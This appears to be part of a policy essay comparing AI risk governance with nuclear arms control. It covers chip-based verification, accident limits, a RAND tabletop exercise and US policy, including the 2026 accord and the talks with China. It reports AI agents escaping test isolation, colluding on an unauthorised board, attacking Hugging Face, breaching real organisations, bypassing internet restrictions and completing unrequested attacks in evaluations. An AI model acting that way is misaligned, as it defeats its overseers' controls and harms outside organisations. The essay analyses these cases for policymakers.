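| War requires an enemy's decision | Accident limits, and laws that ignore the cause of a disaster | Deterrence of the attacker, and the test of purpose |

Specialised chips are the counterpart of uranium. A chip commonly used by companies in 2024 can sustain about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them for 100 days, and an inspector could find and count that many. Baker, a researcher whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that if governments concentrate on chips, verifying AI treaties could become a problem no harder than those they have handled before. MIRI would also draw the red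 line at chips, either at making advanced ones or at gathering many in one place. This approach resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of controlling uranium mines instead of bombs.

The finished model is much harder to control. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The owner of stolen plutonium can discover that it is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Models resemble germs in this way, since someone can grow more germs from a tiny sample. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so others can get them without theft. Chip controls can slow the development of new models but can't retrieve copies of existing ones.

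Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could use physics to calculate whether a bomb might ignite the air, and McNamara's analysts could draw a curve of deaths against the number of warheads. No such curve exists for AI, because the damage depends on who uses a model and how well their victims have protected themselves. Even for nuclear weapons, the calculations became unreliable when they included fires and famine.

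Testers can, however, observe an AI system's behaviour many times, which nobody could do with leaders in a nuclear crisis. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra this way before its release, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how often a model misbehaves in one setting, and planners would still need to estimate how much harm would follow elsewhere.

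Private companies hold the leading AI models, whereas in 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so a treaty could bind the owner. A treaty on AI would work only if each government could control its own companies, as the Biological Weapons Convention expects governments to control private laboratories. Private ownership also complicates sabotage, since a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve shops and hospitals.

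The fourth feature causes the most trouble for planners. Nuclear war usually starts with a leader's decision to attack, perhaps based on false information, but a system that escapes control may do harm without anyone making a hostile decision. The general purpose criterion fails here, because a company that loses control of its model may have had a peaceful purpose. Carl Walske's method of setting limits for accidental explosions would still make sense, and so would the American legal definition of a "catastrophic incident", which covers any man-made disaster.

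### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 planners gained a real example of an attack by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with computer tools. Between 11 and 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them. OpenAI published its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

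The agents had been taking part in a test of hacking ability. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that its main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, more than stealing the answers.

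The agents were communicating, so the behaviour of one affected the others. If each of the 1,200 had independently had a 1 per cent chance of joining, about 12 would have joined, and the odds of 700 joining would have been effectively zero. A company that measured how often a single agent misbehaved would have learned little about what 1,200 might do together. Nuclear engineers had faced a similar problem when one fault could disable several safety devices.

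Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that three Anthropic models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models with tools. It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

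The companies reported most of these events themselves, so the list probably understates what has happened across the industry. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, but the case matters because of what the agents could do without instruction.

### A danger with no enemy behind it

All four kinds of threat in the Pentagon's 2005 strategy assumed an opponent. The DHS formula for deliberate attacks starts with the chance that somebody attempts one, but no person or government had done so at Hugging Face. Emergency law fits such cases better, because the 2022 Act on global catastrophic risk covers accidents as well as attacks.

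The difficulty comes in the first days, when nobody knows the cause. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger, imaginary case before the real one occurred. RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times, each time with ten to sixteen people playing the president's senior security advisers. They first heard of a huge cyberattack that the government could not trace. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive had caused it and were spreading through networks worldwide.

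The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI agents, and some of those responses ruled out others. They asked for quicker ways to identify an attacker, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan written before the crisis. Many thought that if the agents had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues had written that degree of spread into the story, so the exercise is not evidence that agents would spread that far.

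OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company during a diplomatic crisis, Chinese officials would have spent that week looking at an attack from American servers. Under a doctrine of sabotage, they might well have taken it for the start of an American sabotage campaign.

Planners therefore need two of their older methods to deal with uncontrolled agents. During an incident, the agents can coordinate and change their approach, so defenders have to treat them much like human attackers. Before an incident, only the developer can be deterred, and the better model is Walske's limit on accidents. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 10 million leads to an unauthorised attack, there would be about 36 attacks a year. To keep them to one a decade, the chance would have to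 fall to about one in 3.7 billion per task, which is close to the limit Walske set for a warhead over its whole lifetime. Nobody has shown that any AI system meets such a limit, and no government has asked a company to show it.

### The accord, the Force and the talks with China

President Trump dismissed calls for regulation in mid-September 2026, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. OpenAI had just asked for mandatory national rules, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on the industry to slow development. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and set up a board committee, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*,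 September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

These measures are much closer to corporate fraud controls than to a weapons treaty or a reactor licence. The reported terms set no level of harm or probability at which a company must stop. An outside auditor could still be valuable if it had access to incident records that companies would otherwise keep private.

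On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). His appointment suggests that the White House now sees advanced AI partly as a security matter. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and on 5 October the New York City Council questioned witnesses from the laboratories and former employees.

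The U.S. talks with China come closest to the older practice of managing strategic weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios described the plan in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The Chinese statement called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange is due by November.

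The incident channel resembles the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. It suits a danger that no enemy intended, because one government could use it to tell the other that an attack was an accident. The other government would have to believe the message, however, and a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway AI system. The message would be more credible if the company's records came with it. The channel would also be of little use if it covered only disasters, since under a threshold based on deaths the United States would have had nothing to report in July.
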